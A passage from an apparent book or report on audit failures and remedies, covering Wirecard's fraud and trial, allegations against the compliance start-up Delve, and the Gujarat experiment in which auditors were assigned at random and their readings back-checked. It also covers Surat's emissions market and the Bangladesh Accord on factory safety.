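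### KPMG's special audit and the collapse

In October 2019 the Financial Times published internal documents suggesting that much of the partner business was fictitious. Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, another large accounting firm, to test specific accusations rather than to judge whether the accounts as a whole were fair, as an ordinary audit would.

On 22 April 2020, before KPMG had finished, Wirecard announced that the investigation had found no evidence of manipulated accounts. But six days later, KPMG reported that it could not confirm that the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed or verify about €1 billion in the trustee accounts. It had not received the records it needed, partly because the partners did not cooperate. Wirecard's statement resembled the IAEA's "no evidence" finding on South Africa, except that the IAEA had received most of the records it asked for.

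EY was by then auditing the accounts for 2019 and had received confirmations of the balances in the Philippines. In June both banks told EY that the documents were false. On 18 June Wirecard announced that EY could not find sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the company's balance sheet. Four days later Wirecard said the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency. The Philippine central bank said that none of it had entered the country's financial system.

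Both Philippine banks said that junior employees appeared to have helped produce the false documents. External confirmation can therefore also fail if an accomplice in a branch sends the reply. Writing to the bank's head office is much safer, because a branch employee who can sign a false letter can't easily add €1 billion to the central ledger.

Some press reports claimed that people had also posed as bank staff for the auditors, in rooms made to look like part of a bank. This should be treated as an allegation. The dpa-AFX news agency report *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026) lists sham contracts and forged account balances among the evidence of forgery presented at the criminal trial. If the staging happened, it would explain how a visit in person could mislead an auditor. Anyone can rent an office and hire someone to pose as a banker, so a meeting at an address supplied by the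 client can be staged.

An earlier German fraud also relied on faked physical evidence. In the late 1990s, Flowtex built a leasing business with almost 3,000 underground drilling machines that did not exist, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard*. The company owned some real machines and changed their identification plates so that it could present the same ones as different machines. An auditor could have caught this by counting all the machines on the same day.

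### What the regulator and the courts have found

Germany's audit regulator, APAS, concluded in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies of public interest, such as listed companies and banks. It also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. The firm's fine was small compared with the missing €1.9 billion, so the ban was probably the heavier penalty. APAS's conclusion concerned the quality of the audits and did not make EY a party to the fraud.

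The criminal trial of Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, and two other managers began in Munich in December 2022. Prosecutors put the damage from the fraud at €3 billion. By April 2026 the judges had questioned more than 220 witnesses, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard trial shows the risks of slow legal process* (2026), but German investigators could not reach the network of shell companies. Dozens of foreign witnesses could not be found, refused to testify or did not answer. Jan Marsalek, Braun's deputy, fled shortly before the collapse. Söller reports in *Wirecard-Prozess* that Marsalek is living in Moscow under a false identity and probably working for Russian intelligence.

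Nobody at the trial disputes that Wirecard's accounts were false. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran its business in Dubai and has confessed, called the figures "synthetic fictions". The defendants disagree about who knew. Braun says the partner business was real and that Marsalek, Bellenhaus and others stole the profits without his knowledge. The former chief accountant, Stephan von Erffa, also denies taking part.

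In September 2026 the presiding judge described Braun's account as speculation and said the court had found no sign that the partner business existed, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. The insolvency administrator reached the same conclusion about the business and has found no trace of the money. But no known document proves Braun's involvement beyond doubt, and the chat records were missing from his phone when he handed it to prosecutors.

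Braun's lawyers have also argued that he initiated the final audit that brought Wirecard down, as The Irish Times (2023) reported. An innocent chief executive might well do that, but so might a guilty one who was under pressure from investors and had watched auditors accept forged documents for years. Braun also points out that he kept most of his fortune in Wirecard shares. This is somewhat better evidence for him, though selling most of them would have alarmed the market.

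The criminal verdict is due on 14 January 2027, though it may be delayed. Söller expects Braun to be sentenced to 12 to 15 years. In September 2024, a Munich court ordered former board members to pay €140 million in damages in a separate civil case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). That ruling does not settle the criminal charges.

### The allegations against Delve

Wirecard's auditors received forged papers from others. In 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up founded in San Francisco in 2023, of producing both the evidence and the auditor's conclusions about it. Delve sells software that automates the paperwork for security and privacy audits. Much of this paperwork is for a *SOC 2 report*, an accountant's report on how a company protects the data it handles for others. Businesses often ask for one before they buy software.

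The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria for SOC 2. Every report covers security, and a company may add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. Managers describe their system and the controls they have chosen, such as closing employees' accounts on the day they leave. An independent accountant then gives an opinion. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

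A clean opinion applies only to the system that the managers described, so a product they left out may have no protection at all. The opinion is not a certificate, and it does not mean that a product is safe or that hackers cannot get in. The useful part of a Type 2 report is the long list of tests and results at the back. A customer who only asks whether a supplier "has SOC 2" will not learn of any failed tests listed there.

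On 19 March 2026, the post *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) accused the company Delve of faking compliance for its clients. It alleged that Delve produced false evidence, skipped major requirements and wrote the auditors' conclusions for them. It described the supposedly American audit firms as Indian "certification mills" that operated through empty US companies and approved whatever they received. The evidence included a leaked spreadsheet said to list hundreds of draft reports. According to Inc., the accusations also covered near-identical audit reports and certifications under other privacy and health-data rules.

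Delve denies the accusations. It says it does not issue compliance reports and its software collects information and gives auditors access to it. "We have never signed an audit report," it said in April, in a statement quoted in a news report reposted by Infinity Compliance. According to The American Bazaar, customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network, which the company describes as independent, accredited and also used by other platforms. Delve says what its critics call fake evidence consists of templates to help customers document their procedures, and it attributes the similarity between reports to standard industry wording.

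The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Delve could truthfully say it never signed a report even if it had drafted the conclusions, because the auditor would have signed it. The disagreement is over what the auditors did before signing. Similar wording is weak evidence on that point, since honest auditors reuse their own text across clients. A conclusion dated before the client had supplied any evidence would be much stronger, unless it was only a placeholder in a draft.

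According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*, several customers said they were moving to competitors, and Delve "parted ways" with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. Those decisions may reflect worry about reputation as much as knowledge of the facts. The accusations remain unproven, unlike the false accounts at Wirecard. But IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the reports are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be legally liable.

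The case also drew attention to who owns the software. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) says that a growing number of audit firms hold shares in the platforms that build their clients' controls and prepare the evidence. RISCPoint competes in this market, and its claim is not specifically about Delve. But an auditor holding such shares would lose money by reporting that the platform's evidence was unreliable, which adds to the usual conflict of interest from being paid by the auditee.

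### Procedures that expose forged evidence

An auditor can defeat most forgeries by getting the same fact from someone who has no reason to help the auditee. At Wirecard, the auditor could have started by writing to OCBC's head office. It could also have asked Wirecard to move a large, randomly chosen sum, such as €83 million, from the trustee account to an account at a bank the auditor already trusted. A forger who can fake a bank statement still cannot transfer money that does not exist, though a rich one might borrow the sum for a few days. Requesting a second transfer, of a much larger share of the balance and at short notice, would make borrowing harder.

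The revenue could also be checked outside Wirecard. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard keep their own records of payments, and an auditor could have picked some merchants from the partners' lists and contacted them. Cash flow was another warning, as Wirecard burned through €1.1 billion over the years, according to the insolvency administrator's calculations in Vindobona's *Wirecard Scandal* (2025). A company that reports growing profits but keeps borrowing from banks may have an innocent reason, such as rapid expansion. But if its spare cash is always in accounts it can't use, the auditor should ask to see some of it transferred.

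For a SOC 2 report, the auditor can take logs directly from the company's cloud provider instead of accepting screenshots. To test whether the company closes the accounts of people who leave, the auditor should get the list of leavers from the payroll provider. A list prepared by the company might omit people whose accounts were left open, the same problem of completeness that the IAEA faced with South Africa's uranium.

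| Claim | Evidence the auditee can shape | Evidence from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in a trustee account | Trustee's letter, screenshot | Reply from the bank's head office, test transfer |
| Sales through a partner | Contract, partner's spreadsheet | Card network records, calls to merchants |
| Prompt closure of leavers' accounts | Screenshots chosen by the company | Payroll list compared with access logs |
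| Independent audit of a supplier | PDF of a report | Direct confirmation from the accountant |

The last row is for customers, who can contact the accounting firm, check its licence and ask what it tested. That would expose a forged signature, but not an accountant who signed without examining the evidence. A regulator or professional body with access to many reports could also look for firms whose audits never find a failed test. Suppose 30% of honest Type 2 audits find at least one (an invented figure). The chance that 20 independent honest audits in a row find none is then about 0.08%. A firm with such a record should have to explain it to its regulator, which could repeat a few of the firm's tests as a back-check. File histories would also show whether the firm had written its conclusions before it received the evidence.

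### Why ordinary audits miss collusion

Although none of these procedures is unusual, auditors don't use them all on every client, partly because of the cost. KPMG needed about six months to investigate one part of Wirecard's business, and most companies' customers are real. An ordinary audit offers *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no error large enough to mislead investors. Auditors test samples and spend most effort where they think the risk is highest.

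Auditing standards require auditors to consider fraud and remain sceptical, but the standard that applied to the Wirecard audits also allowed them to accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. Similarly, under the European court's ruling on breast implants, a certifier's duty to investigate began with evidence of a problem. The Financial Times had supplied such evidence about Wirecard before EY approved the 2018 accounts, reporting in January 2019 on suspicions of forged contracts at the company's Singapore office.

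Collusion defeats the cross-checks in an ordinary audit. An auditor compares a contract with an invoice, and the invoice with a letter from the customer, on the assumption that mistakes in one will not appear in the others. If the customer is an accomplice, all three will agree. EY said after the collapse that even the most robust procedures might not uncover a fraud of this kind. That is true in general, and the false confirmations from the Philippines support it, but it is a weak defence of the audits for 2016 to 2018 if EY never asked the bank in Singapore.

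Asking at the source can help even when it does not expose the fraud at once, because it forces the cheats to recruit more people. Suppose each accomplice has a 5% chance each year of confessing or making a mistake that exposes the fraud, independently of the others (invented figures again). Three accomplices would keep the secret for five years about 46% of the time, and ten would do so only about 8% of the time. If an auditor accepts a trustee's letter, the fraud needs only the trustee to lie. If the auditor also writes to the bank, calls merchants and checks card records, the fraud depends on people in several organisations, some of whom the company may never have met.

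## The Gujarat experiment on who pays the auditor

Wirecard paid EY to audit its accounts, and PIP paid TÜV Rheinland to certify its implants. Both firms missed a fraud, but this doesn't prove that being paid by the client caused the failure, because clients also pay most of the auditors who catch frauds. A fair test would change the payment arrangement for some companies and keep it for others. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran such a test with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

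### How plants bought their audits

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that GPCB's inspections were not working and added private audits for plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant hired an audit firm, which had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the wastewater and chimney gases, and report the results to the plant and GPCB.

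The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. GPCB could strike off auditors who filed false reports and close plants that filed none.

Audits sold for so little that auditors appeared to be skipping the work. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for a year's audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plants told the researchers that some reports sold for as little as 10,000 rupees. GPCB gave the reports only a cursory review because it thought them too inaccurate to act on. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that GPCB ignored them.

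### What the trial changed

The trial covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. It randomly assigned 233 to new rules for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor. Previously, plants chose their own auditors and could drop one who reported a violation, so audit firms had a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

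The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said, from a central pool that the researchers had raised for the study. The fee covered the average cost of sampling and left a small profit.

Engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen. The colleges were licensed to audit only a more polluting class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked.

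In 2010 the researchers also began paying auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of all back-check readings. In an invented example, an auditor who reported 140 where the back-check found 200 would score −0.6 if the standard deviation was 100. The researchers averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

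This bonus alone was too small to make honest audits more profitable than invented ones. The study estimates that taking the samples added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit. An auditor who did the work and finished in the top half would therefore keep 26,500 rupees, while one who invented the figures and finished last would keep 35,000. Some firms had lower costs, but others must have had another reason to be honest, such as fear of losing their place in the scheme or their certificate.

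### What the auditors reported

In the last season of 2010, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this might happen. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants were above the legal limit for airborne particles from boilers, but the figure in the back-checks was 59%. The auditors placed 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks.

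The back-check readings did not bunch in this way, as they would have if plants had saved money by cleaning their exhaust just enough to pass. The auditors also reported some very clean plants as just below the limit, perhaps because writing down such a figure cost less than measuring.

The table covers all the pollutants together. The percentages follow from the study's regression estimates.

| Share of readings | Old rules, auditors | Old rules, back-checks | New rules, auditors | New rules, back-checks |
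|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 15.5% | 44.3% | 33.1% | 38.5% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 36.7% | 9.7% | 17.9% | 9.4% |

Auditors under the old rules hid violations in about 29% of readings. The new rules cut that to about 5%, a fall of roughly 80%. Around three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year. Adjusting for differences between those plants and the rest reduced the estimated fall from 23 percentage points to 19.

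Cleanups timed for the audit probably explain little of the gap between the audits and the back-checks. Plants knew the dates of the audits but not of the back-checks, so they could have cleaned up for the auditor and made an honest auditor look dishonest. But plants under the new rules also knew their audit dates, and their gap nearly disappeared.

The new rules did more than attract better auditors. In 2010, 15 firms audited plants under both systems. The researchers found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules.

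### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at those that had been under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

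Pollution could fall without much change in compliance because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many stayed above the limit. They made most of the cuts because GPCB was far more likely to punish large violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times. A plant therefore risked very little when an auditor accurately reported a small violation.

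The size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of violations and their other samples also showed high pollution.

### Which rule made the difference

The researchers introduced the rules as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each rule separately. The trial therefore provides no randomised evidence that any single rule works, though it provides some weaker evidence.

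The pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules fell during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the bonus for accuracy began. Reported pollution at the other plants did not jump. The bonus is the most likely cause, though the researchers also drew a new set of auditors that year.

There is also some evidence that back-checks made auditors more accurate. When the colleges began checking plants under the old rules, audit firms that had recently been back-checked became more accurate at those plants. Higher pay alone probably did little, because firms working under both systems had the extra income but still misreported at plants under the old rules.

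The researchers argue that the rules depend on each other. An auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee and still invent the figures. If the plant can choose next year's auditor, a lenient one still gets more work, and an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory bill has to cut corners. This argument is plausible, but it is not a finding of the trial. A government that adopted only the cheapest rule could not cite the trial as evidence that it would work. Gujarat's own three-year limit illustrates the risk of relying on one rule, since it forced plants to change auditors but let them choose the replacement.

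### More inspections, chosen at random

GPCB also inspected plants with its own staff, and the same economists tested whether more of these visits would help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, in which GPCB doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and had to spread the extra visits across the group at random. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials, an environmental engineer and a scientist made each visit. Compliance rose only slightly.

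The probable reason is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When GPCB could choose, half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues used a model based on the trial data to estimate that inspections GPCB chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In an invented example where 50 of 500 plants are extreme polluters, a hundred random visits would reach about ten of them. If GPCB could guess well enough to send 30 of its hundred visits to extreme polluters, it would reach three times as many.

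This is consistent with the argument for random audit dates in the PIP case, because when to visit and whom to visit are separate decisions. A regulator can concentrate on suspicious plants and still arrive on a random day. It also needs to visit some plants it considers clean, chosen at random, or it won't find out when it is wrong about them. The study found that GPCB's targeting helped even though its information about pollution was poor, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

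### Continuous monitoring in Surat

GPCB later required 318 large plants in and around Surat, most of them coal-burning, to install instruments that continuously measured the particles in their chimneys and transmitted the readings. This resembles the sealed thermometer that sends its readings directly to the health department. But *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier randomised trial in which the instruments alone had no effect on emissions. The law let GPCB penalise a plant only on the basis of samples taken in person, so a continuous record of violations carried little risk of a penalty.

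GPCB then created a permit market that put a price on the readings. A random draw put 162 of the plants into the market, and the other 156 stayed under the ordinary limits. GPCB capped total particle emissions from plants in the market at 280 tonnes a month, and later lowered the cap to 170. Each permit covered one kilogram, and plants could trade permits with each other. GPCB gave away 80% of the permits and auctioned the rest.

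A plant that ended a period of four to six weeks without enough permits lost 200 rupees of its deposit for each kilogram the permits didn't cover. In the first period, one plant emitted 4,716 kg but had permits for only 1,456 kg. The 3,260 kg shortfall cost it 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost. It had also failed to pay the deposit, so GPCB closed it for two weeks.

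From September 2019 to April 2021, with a long break for the pandemic, plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time. The figure would have been 97% if GPCB had not given extra permits to plants that had stayed closed after the lockdown. Before the market opened, 66% of these plants had met the ordinary limit, but the two rates are not really comparable because a dirty plant can comply with the market by buying permits. The comparison with the other 156 plants is more informative, and shows that the market cut emissions by 20% to 30%.

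The rule for missing data would be useful in almost any audit. A plant can hide high emissions by unplugging its monitor, so GPCB filled the gaps with estimates that became harsher as more data went missing. "Suddenly, everyone's monitors started working," Michael Greenstone told Think Global Health, an online health publication. Plants outside the market weren't subject to this rule and left more gaps, which makes the comparison less certain. However, Greenstone and colleagues calculate that the estimated effect would be much smaller only if plants in the market emitted at a much higher rate than the others while their monitors were off.

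Plants calibrated their own instruments, so GPCB could still receive readings that were too low. Random back-checks with a second instrument would address this problem, as they did for human auditors.

### Many textile mills and a few large companies

The audit trial took place in one state over two years, under unusually favorable conditions, so its findings may not hold elsewhere. About nine in ten of the plants that filed audits were in textiles, the law set numerical limits for their pollutants, and auditors and back-checkers used the same methods.

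The number of readings matters because two honest readings can differ. Suppose honest measurements taken ten days apart typically differ by one standard deviation (an invented figure). Under the old rules, auditors understated pollution by an average of 0.3 standard deviations, far too little to detect in a single comparison. Over 100 independent comparisons, the random error in the average shrinks to about 0.1 standard deviations, and a bias of 0.3 becomes easy to detect. An auditor who writes one report a year on one large company will never build up that many comparisons.

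Many audits also end in a judgement on which competent auditors may disagree, such as whether a chemical plant's emergency plan is adequate. Paying auditors to agree with a back-checker would encourage them to guess what the back-checker will think. A regulator could instead back-check the parts of the audit that someone else can repeat, such as a count of alarms or a test of a valve.

Random assignment needs many interchangeable auditors. In 2009, 42 firms audited plants in the Gujarat trial, and more auditors volunteered for the new scheme than it could use. In an industry with four large companies and three qualified auditors, a random draw might repeatedly assign a company an auditor that also advises it or works for its main competitor. The regulator could still choose the auditor and set the fee, but it would have to choose by judgement instead of by lottery.

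Accurate reports are also of little use unless the regulator acts on them. In the year before the trial, GPCB had cut off utilities at least once at roughly 10% of the plants that filed audits. Abinaya Sekar, an air quality researcher quoted by Think Global Health, doubts that other parts of India can easily repeat Surat's results. Pollution boards in several states are badly short of staff.

### The case for letting clients pay

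One defence of client-paid auditing is that auditors need time to learn a complicated company's accounts or machinery, and replacing them every year would mean starting from scratch each time. Duflo and colleagues accept this and suggest longer assignments where learning takes longer. But a regulator could make long appointments just as well as the client. Familiarity also doesn't guarantee that an auditor will catch fraud, since EY had audited Wirecard for about a decade before the company's fraud was exposed.

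Another defence is that auditors need a good reputation to win business. An honest company wants people to believe its audit, so it should pay more for an auditor they trust. Even Gujarat provides some support for this. The same economists found in a separate 2013 paper that auditors there with a reputation for accuracy could charge higher prices. Ernst & Young's critical report on Nike's factory in Vietnam also shows that an auditor can report bad news about its client.

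Reputation protects the public only if clients want accuracy and can tell which auditors provide it. Many Gujarat plants seem to have wanted a figure below the limit. Credit ratings provide another test because a few large agencies with valuable reputations dominate that market. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This suggests that a valuable reputation does not remove the conflict of interest, although the study was not an experiment.

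Competition in Gujarat drove the average audit fee below the cost of taking the samples, so the saving came from not doing the audit. This weakens the simplest defence of client-paid audits, which is that they need no public money and competition keeps fees down. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant, including extra monitoring and cleaner equipment, and that the benefit from lower pollution was $7,300. They warn that the estimate rests on strong assumptions and leaves out some of the cost of cutting pollution.

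A compulsory levy on the plants could fund a permanent scheme. The audited companies would still be paying, but that is probably harmless if they can't choose who receives the money or make the fee depend on the findings. The same arrangement could work for other client-paid assessors, including the outside evaluators of AI companies.

A central scheme also creates a new target for bribes, because somebody has to assign the auditors and hire the back-checkers. In the trial, the researchers made the assignments and had no stake in any plant. A government office that did the same job for twenty years would face more temptation, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Drawing the assignments by lot in public would help prevent bribery over who audits which plant. To deter collusion, the regulator could occasionally send two colleges to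 back-check the same plant without telling either about the other.

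## Garment factory certificates and the Bangladesh Accord

Gujarat's pollution regulator often ignored its auditors' reports, but it had the legal power to act on them. Garment factories in Pakistan and Bangladesh had less to fear from their governments. Much of the pressure for safety came from foreign clothing brands, which relied on private audits of their suppliers. Auditors had visited two of these suppliers in the months before disasters struck them, one in 2012 and the other in 2013. After the second disaster, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Under this contract, independent engineers published the hazards they found, and the brands had to make their suppliers fix them.

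### Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a textile factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people. The Italian company RINA had certified the factory three weeks earlier, according to *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* by the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights network. The certificate was for SA8000, a voluntary standard that encourages companies to develop a management system for acceptable working conditions. So RINA, like TÜV Rheinland at PIP, was partly checking how its client checked itself.

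RINA (2018) defended its audit by saying that the factory had complied when auditors assessed it two months before the fire, but that evidence collected afterwards suggested it had since stopped complying. This could explain some hazards, because a manager can lock an exit or pile cloth on a staircase in minutes, but it would be a poor explanation for a missing alarm system. If a factory can become that dangerous within two months of an audit, customers should not rely on its certificate for long.

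In 2018 survivors and labour groups complained about RINA to Italy's National Contact Point, a government office that mediates disputes over the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to OECD Watch, they alleged that RINA should have identified child labour, forced overtime and deficient fire systems. After months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have led to payments to the families and obliged it to improve its audits. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Italy* (2020) reported that the office then recommended that RINA make a "humanitarian gesture". KiK, a German brand that bought from the factory, did pay compensation under pressure, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Clean Clothes Campaign writes open letter to RINA*.

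The complainants also wanted RINA to publish its audit report, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Complaint filed against Italian auditor for ignoring fatal flaws in garment factory*. Without the report, outsiders can't tell whether the auditors missed the hazards or saw them and left them out.

Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed five garment factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,130 people. TÜV Rheinland had audited one of the factories, Phantom Apparel, a few months before the collapse. A member of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a scheme that monitors suppliers' working conditions, had appointed the auditor, according to The Daily Star's *Questions over German inspector's certification for Rana Plaza factory*. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Textile industry certificates more for show than safety* says the audit did not address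 building safety or construction flaws.

An audit of working conditions can be accurate about everything it covers and still fail to protect workers from a weak column. Auditors usually conduct interviews, tour the factory and check wage records, but it takes an engineer with drawings and concrete samples to determine whether a building can carry its load. A brand that read the Phantom report as proof of a safe workplace was relying on it for a structural check that nobody had done.

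Some of the alleged failures were closer to what an ordinary social audit checks. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a legal organisation in Berlin, and its partners filed an OECD complaint in 2016 alleging that TÜV had also failed to notice child labour, a lack of freedom of association and disciplinary measures against workers. Germany's contact point ended the case in mid-2018 without an agreement, and neither this procedure nor the Italian one made an auditor pay anything. The contact point did acknowledge that factory auditing needed reform, and it recommended talks about whether audit reports should be more transparent and whether factory owners should pay for audits, according to ECCHR's *German Ministry of Economic Affairs acknowledges need for reform of factory audits* (2018). ECCHR's *More for show than safety* reports that BSCI had conceded after an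 earlier complaint that it needed to clarify audit firms' liability and the sanctions against them.

### What the brands signed

The Accord began in May 2013 as a five-year agreement between 40 brands, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015, 220 brands had joined. Its text, *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), covered all of a brand's suppliers in the country, so a brand could not put forward only its best factories.

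Each brand sorted its suppliers into three tiers. Tier 1 had to account for at least about 30% of the brand's production by volume, and Tiers 1 and 2 together for about 65%. Factories in both tiers had to accept inspections and make repairs, and those in Tier 1 also received fire safety training. Tier 3 factories, which filled occasional or small orders, got a limited first inspection. Any found to be high-risk had the same duties as Tier 2 factories. The Accord also published a single list of suppliers, including subcontractors, without revealing which brand bought from which factory. The list depended on the brands' own data, but workers could notice if their factory was missing.

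A steering committee chose the chief safety inspector. Brands and unions had three seats each, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, supplied a neutral chair. The inspector could not also work for a company, union or factory. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports unless there was clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence. Brands paid for the programme in proportion to their production in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. As in the Gujarat trial, the factories did not choose or pay their inspectors. A brand could ask the inspector to accept the brand's own inspections as part of the programme if it handed over all the findings, but the Accord's staff still had to visit each factory at least once.

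The inspector had two weeks to write a report and send it to the factory's managers, its safety committee, any union there and the brands. The report had to be made public within six weeks, along with any repair plan. If the inspector saw a severe and imminent danger, the managers and workers' representatives had to be told immediately. TÜV's reports on PIP, by contrast, went to PIP. Publication lets workers compare a report with the building they work in, though it doesn't make the report accurate.

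Brands then had to make their suppliers carry out the repairs by fixed deadlines. A factory that refused would receive a notice and a warning, and finally lose the brand's business. This threat is much stronger when many brands make it together. Suppose a factory earns $400,000 a year in equal parts from five brands and needs repairs costing $250,000 (invented figures). If one brand leaves, the factory loses $80,000 a year, and its losses take more than three years to exceed the cost of the repairs. If all five leave, that happens within the first year.

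Several clauses addressed the losses that a bad inspection report could cause factories and workers. Brands had to negotiate commercial terms that made repairs financially feasible, and could also offer loans or pay for the work directly. They had to keep their orders from Tier 1 and Tier 2 factories at previous levels for at least two years, if that was commercially viable. Factories that closed for repairs had to keep paying their workers for up to six months. Without that rule, a worker who reported a cracked wall could have put her own wages at risk.

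Workers could also refuse to enter a building that they reasonably believed was unsafe, without losing pay. This clause responded to Rana Plaza, where cracks had appeared the day before the collapse and managers sent people in anyway. Every supplier had to have a safety committee with workers in at least half the seats. Workers, who see the factory on days when no auditor comes, could also complain confidentially to the inspector. They have since filed more than 4,000 safety and health complaints, according to the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026) and its earlier updates. The remedies have included reinstatement, sick leave and compensation for injuries.

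The last part of the design applied to the brands. Any party could take a dispute to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide it by majority vote. Either side could then appeal the decision to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

The two global federations, IndustriALL and UNI, used this clause against two brands in 2016. The cases depended on whether the brands had made suppliers meet repair deadlines and had agreed terms that let the suppliers afford the work, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*. Both brands settled. IndustriALL reported that one agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for workers in supply chains. The tribunal closed both cases on 17 July 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's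 *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018).

The settlements showed that the clause could cost a brand money, but they also limited its deterrent effect. The brands' names remain secret, so customers could not react. Because the tribunal never decided the claims, it did not establish how much a brand must contribute for repairs to be "financially feasible".

### Hazards found and repaired

The RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body, now carries out the inspections. The table gives figures from the council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) for 30 June 2026, when the programme covered 1,773 factories.

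| | Hazards | Engineers have verified the repair | Verified, or factory says it is ready to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, electrical and structural, first inspection | 95,912 | 81% | 87% |
| Fire, electrical and structural, later inspections | 60,413 | 81% | 89% |
| Boilers | 23,871 | 13% | 73% |

Engineers found nearly 40% of the fire, electrical and structural hazards on return visits. Some may be old defects that the first inspection missed, and others may have come with new floors or machines. A certificate based only on the first visit would have left them out. In November 2025 the engineers made 517 inspections at 337 of the 1,881 factories covered at the time, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Monthly Report November 2025* (2026). At that rate they would visit the average factory every five to six months.

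The last two columns separate what an engineer has checked from what a factory has claimed. They differ by 7 percentage points, or about 11,000 repairs, for fire, electrical and structural hazards, and by 60 points for boilers. The council began regular follow-up inspections of boilers only in June 2025, so the backlog is not evidence that factories are lying, but the public still has only the factories' claims for most boiler repairs.

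An older report also put progress at 81%, but according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*, that figure combined repairs "reported or verified as fixed". The current 81% is stronger evidence because it includes only verified repairs.

In June 2025, only 646 of 1,875 factories, about a third, had completed every repair from their first inspection, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Monthly Report June 2025* (2025). Even a verified percentage of completed repairs can hide serious hazards, because a missing label and a weak column may each count as one finding. Since January 2026 the council has therefore published separate figures for the hazards most likely to kill people, such as blocked escape routes. The public can also look up individual factories and read their inspection reports and repair plans.

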